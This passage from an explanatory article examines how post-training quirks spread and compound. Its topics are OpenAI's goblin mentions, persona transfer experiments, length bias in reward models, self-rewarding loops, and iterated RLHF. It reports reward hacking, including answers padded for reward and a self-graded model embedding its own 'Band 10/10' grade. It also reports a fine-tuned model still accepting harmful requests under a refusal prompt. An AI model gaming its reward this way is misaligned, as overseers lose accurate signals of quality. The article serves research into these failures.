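Independent researchers have since tested whether a model trained to mention goblins under one system prompt also mentions them under others, using models small enough to retrain many times. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer 10,000 ordinary user requests with an instruction always to include a goblin. They kept the answers that did so and set aside 1,000 requests for testing. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on the goblin answers, each under a different system prompt, and counted goblin mentions under the training prompt and under others.

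When Qwen was trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", its goblin habit spread to other prompts. The model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and in an average of 39.4% under the others. The gap was smaller for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, at 60.1% and 50.5%. When the training prompt was instead the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, Qwen's habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts.

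This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's explanation that the goblin mentions spread from that persona, but a further experiment makes the two easier to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues first trained the model without a system prompt to mention goblins, then trained it to do so again under one of three other prompts.

| Training | Goblin rate under the later training prompt | Average under other prompts |
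|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a specific prompt had almost no effect elsewhere in a fresh model. In a model that already mentioned goblins by default, the same training raised the rate elsewhere from 46.4% to 68.0%. OpenAI's models may have been in a similar position. If GPT-5.1 already had a slight goblin habit in ordinary conversation, then rewarding goblins under the Nerdy prompt in later models could have strengthened them everywhere. (Zhao and colleagues' explanation involves how far a prompt moves the model from its default character.)

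The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on answers that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward that tended to favour goblins, and these differences could change the outcome. The experiment shows that a habit trained under one prompt can either spread to other prompts or stay confined to that one, and that the model's earlier training can determine which happens. It doesn't establish how OpenAI's much larger models behaved, which would take evidence from OpenAI's own training runs.

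### The five-step loop

Transfer can explain how goblins got out of the Nerdy setting within one model. To explain why they increased from model to model, OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic appears more often in rollouts.
4. Developers use those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The next model produces the tic even more readily.

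The audit is relevant to the first three steps. For the fourth, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found "many datapoints" containing "goblin" and "gremlin", but it gives no count and no comparison with an earlier model's data. Some mentions are expected in a large training set, since people ask for fantasy stories. Without a baseline, it is hard to judge how far the data had drifted, or how many of the mentions came from rollouts rather than other text.

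The fifth step is the least certain. To show that these examples made GPT-5.5 worse, OpenAI would need to train a comparable model without them, and it doesn't report having done so. It says the habit could have reached ordinary conversations through transfer during reinforcement learning or through reuse of outputs in fine-tuning, but it doesn't separate the two effects. It adds that outputs can also return through preference data. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had identified the faulty reward, so the model may have had both that reward and the goblin-filled examples. Either would be expected to increase mentions.

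Four small training runs could separate the effect of the reward from the effect of reusing creature examples as training data: one with both, one with only the reward, one with only the examples, and one with neither. If the examples alone raised the goblin rate, reuse would be enough to carry the habit into the next model after the reward was removed. If the rate rose only in the runs with the reward, most of the growth would come from reinforcement learning, and the goblins in the data would be mainly a result of it. The two causes could also reinforce each other, as the experiments on Qwen suggest. The run with both would then show a larger increase than the two single-cause runs added together.

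The loop is still plausible. Each of its steps is common in post-training, and a tic that got through all of them would grow as the log-odds model predicts. But OpenAI's published evidence is considerably stronger for the reward's role than for the recycling of model outputs into training data, and goblin mentions would be a case of compounding across generations only if that recycling contributed to them.

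### The fixes

To address the cause, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, stopped using the reward that favoured goblins in training, and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex for that model.

Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the instruction in a document that OpenAI had posted on GitHub with the code for the command-line version of Codex. The instruction tells the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The model reads this text before it starts work, and the text does not change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a short command for users who would rather "let the creatures run free". The command copies the instructions, deletes every line that mentions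 goblins, and starts Codex with the rest.

An instruction like this may not suppress a trained habit completely. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, which it then did every time. When a system prompt told it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none with the same prompt. A goblin habit may be easier to suppress, but the instruction is still best understood as a patch for a model OpenAI had already trained.

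The data filter affects what the next model learns, and its accuracy depends on its list of words. It can remove legitimate mentions of frogs and miss verbal habits that don't involve creatures.

The newest model in OpenAI's post, GPT-5.5, began training before OpenAI knew what caused the goblin and gremlin mentions, so the post contains no measurements from a model trained with the reward removed and the data filtered. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* was therefore premature in describing the post as explaining how the company "finally addressed" the behaviour. OpenAI seems to have made no later public statement on whether the fixes held.

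Fewer goblin mentions in a later product would not be enough to show that the model had lost the habit, because an instruction could be suppressing it. A better test would remove any such instruction, give the new model the old Nerdy prompt, and count mentions of creatures in its answers to a fixed set of questions. The test could also check whether other playful words had become more common in place of goblins. OpenAI says its investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour, so it should be able to run a test like this.

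### Customs, bugs and paperclips

OpenAI presents the episode as a fault that engineers could trace and repair, and says it shows that many small incentives shape a model. Oks sees some merit in treating such quirks as technical bugs but prefers to compare them with the stranger customs of human cultures.

Oks's argument draws on Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures evolve. Farmers in ancient Mesoamerica who lived mainly on maize risked pellagra, a fatal wasting disease, unless they soaked the grain in water and ash. The disease developed so slowly that it was hard to connect with the food, so the safest course was to copy everything that healthy people did with their maize. This preserved the soaking, along with practices that had no particular effect, such as blowing on the maize before cooking it or swaddling certain cobs like newborn babies. Oks thinks post-training puts a language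 model in a similar position. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every small step of the text. In post-training, he writes, it gets far fewer corrections, each for a whole output, and so it reproduces everything in a successful answer because the reward doesn't show which part earned it.

The comparison fits distillation quite well, since the new model copies whole answers, including any mention of goblins. Oks is wrong about the feedback there, because supervised fine-tuning also corrects the model at every step of the example. The model copies the goblin along with everything else because the example contains it. The comparison fits reinforcement learning less well. A single score for a long answer gives every word in it some undeserved credit, but a word that has nothing to do with the score will also appear in low-scoring answers, so the credit and blame roughly cancel over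 many comparisons. Vague feedback alone would therefore make tics more or less common at random. A tic is much more likely to keep growing in release after release if answers that contain it consistently score higher, which is the pattern OpenAI found in the Nerdy reward.

The missing word-swap test would show whether the goblins resemble the swaddled cobs. If the reward favoured only playfulness, they do, because the goblins added nothing to the score and merely accompanied the playfulness that raised it. If the reward favoured goblins directly, the model had correctly learned what raised its score, and the scoring was at fault. Oks calls the process "overfitting", but that word would then be misleading, since goblins would have kept earning reward on new prompts.

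Oks concludes that such oddities are inevitable when a capable system learns from sparse and coarse feedback. He may be right that there will always be some, but that doesn't mean developers are stuck with any particular one. OpenAI could compare the scores of thousands of outputs for the same task, whereas a farming village had no comparable way to test its maize.

Some people concerned with AI safety saw the goblin mentions as a more serious precedent. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In their view, the catastrophe in this story has distracted people from the simpler mechanism behind it, in which training rewards a behaviour that only approximates what the designers want, and the behaviour then persists in situations where it serves no purpose. The goblin mentions are an example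 of this mechanism in a commercial product, and they did not require the model to plan or to be especially intelligent.

The economist Joshua Gans disputes the paperclip story. He argues that an AI seeking dangerous power would have to create a more capable AI to get it, and would then face the same control problem that humans face with AI, so it would have reason to hold back. His objection doesn't apply to the goblin mentions, which spread without any such decision. The mentions aren't evidence against him either, because he disputes whether an AI would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, and a model that calls software bugs gremlins has only picked up a habit of speech. The episode supports the first, undramatic part of the paperclip argument and doesn't affect the rest.

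Some critics also called OpenAI's fix superficial and warned that a superintelligent system wouldn't let its makers undo a comparable mistake. The first criticism is fair for the Codex instruction, but less so for removing the reward and filtering the data. In their warning, the critics assume a system that resists correction, and the goblin case is not an example of that.

The goblins were unusually easy to find because anyone can search for a rare noun. It is much harder to notice that a model has begun to hedge slightly more, or to settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous request more often than it should. Quirks like these may be far more common than the ones that become jokes, but nobody knows how many go unnoticed. Even though OpenAI could search for the word, it first measured the goblins in November and did not connect them with the Nerdy personality until GPT-5.4, which came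 out in March.

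## Answer length and models that grade themselves

Length is much easier to study than mentions of goblins, because every answer has a length and a program can count it. Anyone with an open model can also rerun the training with a different reward. Researchers have therefore run controlled comparisons for length, which OpenAI did not report for goblin mentions.

### Reward gained at equal length

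In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers and was told to make one of them unhelpful.

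On all three datasets, training raised the reward and made answers longer. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared the average reward within each bucket before and after training. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, and training raises the share of long answers from 50% to 90%. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the average within each bucket stays the same, so the whole gain comes from length.

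| Dataset | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain at equal length | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 98% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 47% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 73% |

The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks because answers more than doubled in length, so few length buckets contained answers from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues repeated the run with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average answer to 120 tokens and made the comparison fairer. The gain was much smaller in that run, and length explained about 85% of it. Stack probably did better because its answers were already close to the maximum length when training began, so writing more could add little reward.

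Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone. The reward was highest at a target length and fell on either side of it. They used language models as simulated raters to compare the resulting policy with the model before reinforcement learning. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Dataset | Ordinary reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight untrained answers |
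|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward that ignored the content of the answers did about as well as one trained on thousands of comparisons. A preference for long answers among the simulated raters can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight ordinary answers was longer than the length-trained model's answers but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty matters because padding and repetition would take the policy far from the reference model, so the model can lengthen its answers with the least penalty by writing more description. When they removed the penalty, the win rate on RLCD dropped from 64% to 51%.

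### Are longer answers better?

A longer answer can contain more information, and Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate. If people prefer fuller answers, a reward that favours length is working as intended.

The objection has some merit, but it doesn't explain how much length the training added. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and the ordinary one 230, with nearly the same win rate. The other 112 tokens earned reward without making the answers noticeably better. Singhal and colleagues got a similar result by changing the preference data. They added pairs in which an answer that had lost its own comparison was marked as better than an answer to a different question, so that the reward model had to learn relevance. The new WebGPT policy averaged 139 tokens and won 49% of its comparisons with the ordinary one.

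The human choices in the data were also far less tied to length than the reward model's scores were. On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores for eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model matched people's choices 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always picking the longer answer.

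Singhal and colleagues traced the exaggeration to the few comparisons that were easy for the reward model, which learned little from most pairs. When the model was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, including in most cases where it was confident but wrong.

The length bias was hard to remove. Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked very well on Stack, where answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before any reinforcement learning, and beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, little better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely changed. Changes to the reinforcement learning, including an explicit penalty for length, reduced the growth in some cases, but answers still ended up longer than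 at the start in every run that trained successfully.

### Length over rounds of self-grading

These experiments cover one round each. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran a loop in which the model judged its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on about 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The resulting model, M1, wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three separate grades out of five. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair.

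Yuan and colleagues trained on the pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The resulting model, M2, wrote and graded the answers used to train M3.

| Model | Trained on | Average answer length | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Human examples | 1,092 | 9.94% |
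| M2 | M1's grades | 1,552 | 15.38% |
| M3 | M2's grades | 2,552 | 20.44% |

Answers grew by 42% in the first self-graded round and by 64% in the second, although the grading instructions reserved the fifth point for answers "without extraneous information". The lengths are probably in characters, the usual unit for the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

Two rounds are too few to establish that the increases in length compound. If lengths follow a bell curve and the reward rises steadily with length, the compounding formula adds the same number of characters every round. Here the first round added 460 and the second added 1,000. The model's preference for length may have strengthened, or its answers may have become more varied in length, which gives selection a larger effect. A simpler possible explanation is that the second round used 6,942 preference pairs and the first only 3,964.

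Yuan and colleagues blindly rated answers to 50 prompts and found that later models had a larger advantage over an ordinary fine-tuned one. The model also improved as a judge, agreeing with human rankings of paired answers 78.7% of the time at M1 and 81.7% at M3. So a judge can become more accurate overall while the answers it selects keep getting longer.

However, accuracy fell on tests with fixed correct answers, from 60.3% at M1 to 57.7% at M3 on grade-school maths problems and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues note that the added length may have contributed to the win rates, which were based on GPT-4's judgments, and that they had not established whether reward hacking could occur in their loop. Without a correction for length, it is unclear how much of the doubling in win rate came from better answers.

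### Length control

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta and two universities, calls this growth "length explosion" and adds a rule to stop it. Answers with nearly equal grades count as equally good, and length decides between them. A setting called ρ determines how close the grades must be, and when it is 0, only the grades count. If the grades for one prompt run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.1, the shortest answer graded 4.8 or higher becomes the preferred answer, and the longest answer graded 3.2 or lower becomes the rejected one.

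The researchers ran four rounds of self-rewarding with this rule, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Average length stayed between 1,940 and 2,005 characters, compared with 1,943 before the first round. The *length-controlled* win rate, which statistically corrects for the effect of length on the verdict, rose from 25.5% to 35.5%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on writing more, so a model can get better without its answers growing longer.

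To see what the rule contributed, they repeated the fourth round with different settings, each time starting from the same third-round model.

| Setting in round four | Length (characters) | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round four | 1,967 | 34.59% | 34.87% |
| ρ = 0 (no control) | 2,063 | 36.11% | 34.68% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.37% | 35.49% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 31.95% | 35.83% |

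A developer who looked only at the ordinary win rate would switch the control off. The length-controlled win rate is higher with the control on, but only by about a point. The judge still scores long answers higher, and the rule offsets this by selecting shorter ones, so a poorly chosen ρ can make answers too short. Discarding answers above 2,500 characters lowered both win rates.

One uncontrolled round added only 5% to the length here, far less than in Yuan and colleagues' loop. But the starting models were very different, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through post-training and wrote longer answers than M2 did. The experiment didn't include four uncontrolled rounds, so it can't show how far length would have grown.

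The paper's main proposal was to train the model's grading as well. The model compared pairs of its own judgements, acting as what the paper calls a *meta-judge*, and then trained on the ones it chose. This raised the final length-controlled win rate to 39.4%, but it also strengthened biases unrelated to length. When two judgements gave different grades to the same answer, the meta-judge initially chose the higher grade 63% of the time. After one round of training it did so 98% of the time, which raised the odds from 1.7 to about 42. When the grades were equal, how often it chose the first judgement rose from 48% to 88%.

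The judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. It also began giving grades such as 4.75, although the instructions required whole points. The researchers trained the grading in only the first two rounds.

Length control also had to become stricter. In the fourth round with the trained judge, answers grew from 2,064 to 2,127 characters at ρ = 0.3, though the same setting had shortened them considerably with the other judge. Raising ρ to 0.4 brought the length down to 2,003. A correction that works for one judge may be too weak for the next, so a developer has to keep measuring length even after the problem seems solved.

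Length bias was still a concern in the 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues. But the figures above come from Llama models that are several generations old, so they don't measure how strong the bias is in current commercial systems.

### Grading without criteria

The judges in these loops had a rubric and some training on human rankings. A model's own preferences could matter more without them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses an extreme case in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. Each round uses the current model as the reference model. Putting that reward into the formula for the best policy gives

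$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y)/\beta} = \pi_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

This reward multiplies the log-odds between any two answers by 1 + 1/β each round, whereas a fixed reward uplift adds a constant amount. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question and gives one of them 55% of the time. With β = 1, the log-odds double each round, and that answer's share rises to 60%, 69%, 83% and then 96% over four rounds. The model gets better if the favoured answer is correct and becomes very consistently wrong if it isn't.

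This kind of self-reward wouldn't spread a rare quirk like the goblins, because it favours whatever is already most likely. It would also tend to shorten answers, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer texts usually have lower probabilities. Training a model on its own grades can therefore lengthen or shorten its answers, depending on how it produces the grades.

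In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (October 2026), Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on rewards it gave itself. After each answer, Zhong asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and used that number as the reward for the answer. In half the runs, Zhong told the model that it was in training and could shape itself, then asked, "What reward do you want to give yourself from 0 to 9?" In the other half, Zhong asked only, "What reward would you give to your above response, from 0 to 9?"

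Each run lasted 600 steps and used 2,400 prompts once each, mostly about the model itself, with some moral dilemmas. The training method, GRPO, compared 16 answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The rating reply earned reward only for naming a valid number, so Zhong did not directly train the model to give high ratings. But training made any answer that tended to be followed by a high rating more likely.

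Zhong ran 30 random seeds with each follow-up. All 60 runs began with the same model and the same prompts in the same order, but they produced noticeably different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, some wrote about bliss or love of the universe, one type sounded like a Party loyalist, and another produced nonsensical strings of hyphenated words. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

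The recurring phrase "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10" came close to pure reward hacking because it included the grade for the grader to give. The model that wrote the phrase was also the only grader, so the phrase could spread without any outside rater liking it.

Some of the apparent personalities may only reflect a habit of saying yes. The untrained model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering, while many trained versions claimed feelings or consciousness and a few claimed to suffer. But Zhong found that many of the trained versions also answered "Yes" to almost any question, and a model with that habit will say yes when asked if it is conscious. Zhong tried to account for this by filtering out the models that said yes too often.

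Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Still, the work shows that when a model supplies its own reward, chance during training can be enough to make copies of it diverge widely. If Qwen had started with one strong preference, such as for blissful answers, most runs should have drifted toward it.

It is much weaker evidence that the runs amplified preferences the model already had. Before training, Qwen gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies to the plain grading question, and 42 of those numbers were 9. It is hard to infer the model's preferences from grades this sparse and this bunched at the top. A more direct test would be to have the untrained model grade many pairs of answers that differ in one feature, then check whether the features it favoured became more common after training. Runs with random rewards would be a useful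 control. If they produced an equally wide range of personas, noisy training alone could explain the variety, and the self-given grades might be irrelevant.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general framework for such questions, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A similar measurement on the Qwen runs might show whether a persona spread because it earned higher grades.

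The Qwen runs also lacked most of the conditions of commercial training. The model was tiny, the prompts were mostly about the model itself, and no outside reward constrained its behaviour. Each run was one stretch of reinforcement learning, with no distillation into a successor. Developers are more likely to see the kind of drift Yuan and colleagues found, where the judge's bias has a known direction and researchers can measure it before training starts. In the Qwen runs, even someone who knew the starting model and every prompt could not have predicted which of the 60 personas a run would produce.

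## Retraining the reward model each round

The compounding arithmetic is based on the assumption that a tic earns the same uplift in every round. Retraining the reward model after each round on comparisons of the newest answers could keep that uplift from repeating if raters mark down what the old reward model overrated. Developers widely use this cycle, called *iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

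Two studies seem to disagree about whether retraining the reward model each round works. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this retraining can leave a reward model's mistakes in place, because new labels cover only what the policy currently produces.

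### Four rounds of fresh labels

Wolf and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a public framework for simulating human feedback. Their policy was Pythia-410M, a small open language model that they first fine-tuned on example answers. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, called the *gold* reward model, stood in for human raters and picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on those choices, then optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and used both reward models to score answers to 2,000 unseen instructions.

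Gao and colleagues had used the same kind of stand-in, a gold reward model in place of human raters, for a single round. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why the gold model is larger than the proxy. Human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, so the gold model should also be too complex for the proxy to capture fully.

A developer who repeats the cycle has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. The study compared several options for each decision.

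| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the new reward model | The latest round's only; all rounds' pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Which reward the policy optimises | The latest reward model; the mean or minimum score from all of them; one model with their parameters averaged |
| Where the policy starts | The original fine-tuned model; the latest policy; a blend of the previous starting point and the latest policy |

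In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had drifted more than about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at that distance, however the researchers had combined the comparisons. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also narrowed. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

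Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the others. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, so pooling probably helped mostly by supplying more data, and less by preserving information from earlier rounds.

The runs that used only the latest comparisons are the best evidence that fresh labels help. Their reward model had as many comparisons in round four as in round one, but the round-four comparisons came from a policy that had already learned to exploit a reward model. This change was enough to prevent the collapse, although the researchers ran this version with only four seeds.

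Average scores may make the improvement look more complete than it was. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the two distributions diverged again as the policy drifted far from the original model, and they diverged fastest in the first round. Errors among the highest-scoring answers matter most because training reinforces those answers.

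The distances are also much larger than the roughly 3 nats needed to spread a rare word to half of all answers. In this study, the benefits of fresh labels were clearest from about 50 nats upward. The study shows that retraining can prevent a general breakdown in quality, but a single word could spread through most answers long before the policy reached that range. Neither study counted particular words or phrases.

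### Where the policy restarts

Whether the policy recovered from overoptimisation depended on which model each round started from. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. When each round restarted from the original model, with comparisons sampled in the same way, performance improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety, because after prolonged optimisation the policy's answers had become so uniform that later training had few alternatives to reinforce.

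Blending the latest policy with the previous starting point gave steady improvement on average. But it didn't fix the seeds that had overoptimised badly, and it performed worse than a full restart.

The log-odds formula gives another reason to expect this. Let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be a tic's uplift under each round's reward model. If every round continues from the latest policy and measures the KL penalty from there, the effects add up:

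$$\mathrm{logit}(p_k) = \mathrm{logit}(p_0) + \frac{\delta_1+\delta_2+\dots+\delta_k}{\beta}$$

If every round restarts from the original model, only the current reward matters:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_k) = \mathrm{logit}(p_0) + \frac{\delta_k}{\beta}$$

Suppose a tic starts in 0.1% of answers, β is 0.1, and the tic's uplift is 0.1 in each of three rounds. Raters then notice it, and the fourth reward model gives it no uplift. With restarts, the tic returns to 0.1%. Without them, it stays at 2%, because a neutral reward doesn't remove a habit the policy already has. Getting back to 0.1% in one round would take an uplift of −0.3, so the raters would have to dislike the tic enough to produce a penalty three times as large as the uplift in each earlier round.

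After a restart, the policy has to relearn everything useful from the same starting point, and Wolf and colleagues note that this limits how far it can improve. The protection also depends on the starting model being free of the tic. In their experiment, the starting point was always the original fine-tuned model, whereas a model distilled from the latest policy would already have the tic.

### When the policy supplies the training data

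Gauthier and colleagues studied what happens when the policy and the reward model keep adjusting to each other without such restarts. The cycle runs as follows:

1. The reward model overrates some outputs and underrates others.
2. Training moves the policy toward outputs with high scores, whether the scores reflect real quality or overrating.
3. Raters label the policy's new outputs, so the new labels say little about outputs it has stopped producing.
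4. The developer updates the reward model on those labels, which may correct the errors they reveal.
5. The policy trains against the updated reward model and may move on to other outputs that it overrates.

*Alignment collapse* is a term for a failure that can occur when the reward model is retrained each round. A policy trained without accounting for its effect on the reward model exploits that model's blind spots, and over repeated rounds it drifts toward outputs that score well but aren't good. It never reaches the outcome that a policy trained to account for this effect would reach.

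Their simplest example replaces text with a list of 50 numbers. Three of the numbers are *signal*, which people care about, and the other 47 are *noise*. The true utility of an output y is

$$U(y) = 10\,e^{-0.3\,\lVert y-y^*\rVert^2}$$

The ideal output y\* has 2 for each signal number and 0 for each noise number, which gives a utility of 10. Utility falls as an output moves away from y\* in any direction.

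The reward model can't represent such a peak because its score, w·y, is just a weighted sum of the numbers in the output. The weights start near 1 for the signal and near 0 for the noise, with random errors of about 0.1. The policy maximises this score minus a penalty of (β/2)‖y‖², with β = 0.2, which stands in for the KL penalty by discouraging large outputs.

Gauthier and colleagues analyse a version in which the policy finds the best output exactly in each round. That output is y = w/β, a rescaled copy of the weights. The reward model then receives the output's true utility and reduces its error. Leaving out a very small weight decay, the update is

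$$w_{\text{new}} = \left(1 + \frac{\eta}{\beta}\,\bigl(U(y) - w\cdot y\bigr)\right) w$$

where η is the learning rate. The quantity in the large brackets is a single number, so it scales all 50 weights by the same factor. If the reward model predicted 8 and the true utility was 5, every weight shrinks by the same percentage, including the weights on the signal. The relative weight on noise never changes, and the policy never produces an output that would reveal the mistake.

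With the experiment's settings and starting errors of typical size, this process settles at a true utility of about 3.9 out of 10. The best output with the same mixture of signal and noise would reach about 6.1. The policy overshoots that output because the linear reward model always gives a higher score to a larger output in the same direction.

At the end point the reward model also predicts 3.9. This is exactly right for the only output it receives, so more labels on that output would not change the model. A developer who checked the latest reward model against fresh labels would find perfect agreement, even though the policy achieves less than half of the possible utility.

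Wolf and colleagues call a reward model *performatively stable* if it would come out the same after the developer optimised a policy against it and retrained it on the resulting outputs. They reason that such a model would not be overoptimised, since it still performs optimally on the outputs it led to. But the linear example ends at a stable point of this kind with poor outputs, so stability alone doesn't show that iterated training has succeeded. In Wolf and colleagues' language-model experiment, the gold score did rise across rounds, which is better evidence of success than a narrowing gap between proxy and gold.

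Goblins could take the place of the noise in this example. If every playful answer from the current model mentions a goblin, a poor rating can lower the reward for both playfulness and goblins. Even if the raters are completely accurate, the reward model can't separate the two without playful answers that lack goblins.

Gauthier and colleagues write that retraining reinforces the reward model's errors. This slightly overstates what happens in the exact version of the example, where the relative error on the noise stays the same. In their simulation of 300 rounds, with one small policy step per round, the noise in the policy's output grew and true utility fell. They also describe a milder failure, in which the reward model corrects each error, but by then the policy has moved to another poorly covered region.

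### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed correction starts from the fact that a policy's outputs affect its future rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning ignores this and treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues treat the cycle as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves and a follower responds. The policy leads by producing outputs, and the reward model follows by fitting their labels. A policy that took the response into account would maximise an *effective reward*:

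$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\; I(x,y)\rangle$$

Here r is the score from the reward model after it has adapted to the policy's outputs. The direction ḡ is the change in the reward model's parameters that would most quickly raise the policy's average score. The *influence* I(x,y) is how those parameters would shift if output y had slightly more weight in the training data. The product of ḡ and I(x,y) is the *parameter-steering term*, which is positive when training on y would raise the policy's average score and negative when it would lower it.

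*Foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO) adds this term to the policy's objective. Calculating the term exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter in the reward model. For a reward model with 70 million parameters, the matrix would have about 5 quadrillion entries.

The *relaxed* version considers only how training on an output would change that output's own score. When the reward model learns by reducing squared error, the correction is

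$$-\gamma\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2$$

where U is the output's true utility, ∇r is the gradient of its score with respect to the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength. Suppose γ‖∇r‖² is 0.5 for two outputs. One scores 8 but is worth only 5, so its corrected score is 6.5. The other scores 7 but is worth 8, so its corrected score is 7.5. The ranking reverses in favour of the better output.

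The relaxed version may also be safer than the exact one. The exact term could favour an output because labelling it makes the reward model score the policy's other outputs too highly. The relaxed term leaves out effects on other outputs, so it always penalises overrated outputs and favours underrated ones.

In the linear example, the relaxed correction brought the policy close to the ideal output. But the correction includes the true utility U, so it gave the policy direct information about U that the ordinary policy didn't have. A real developer doesn't know U for every output, and wouldn't need a reward model if they did.

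The *lookahead* version avoids this requirement by comparing the reward model before and after its latest update. If the update lowered an output's score, the reward model was probably overrating that output and may still be doing so. The developer has to store the previous reward model and calculate extra gradients, but needs no additional labels.

To test both versions on text, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, for 500 steps with one prompt per step. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers of up to 32 tokens and was then fine-tuned on the answer the reward model scored highest. A frozen copy of the original Llama model wrote a reference answer and labelled which was better, that answer or the chosen one. The reward model was then trained on this label. With FPO, the choice among the eight answers also took the steering correction into account.

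Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

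General ability barely differed. All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

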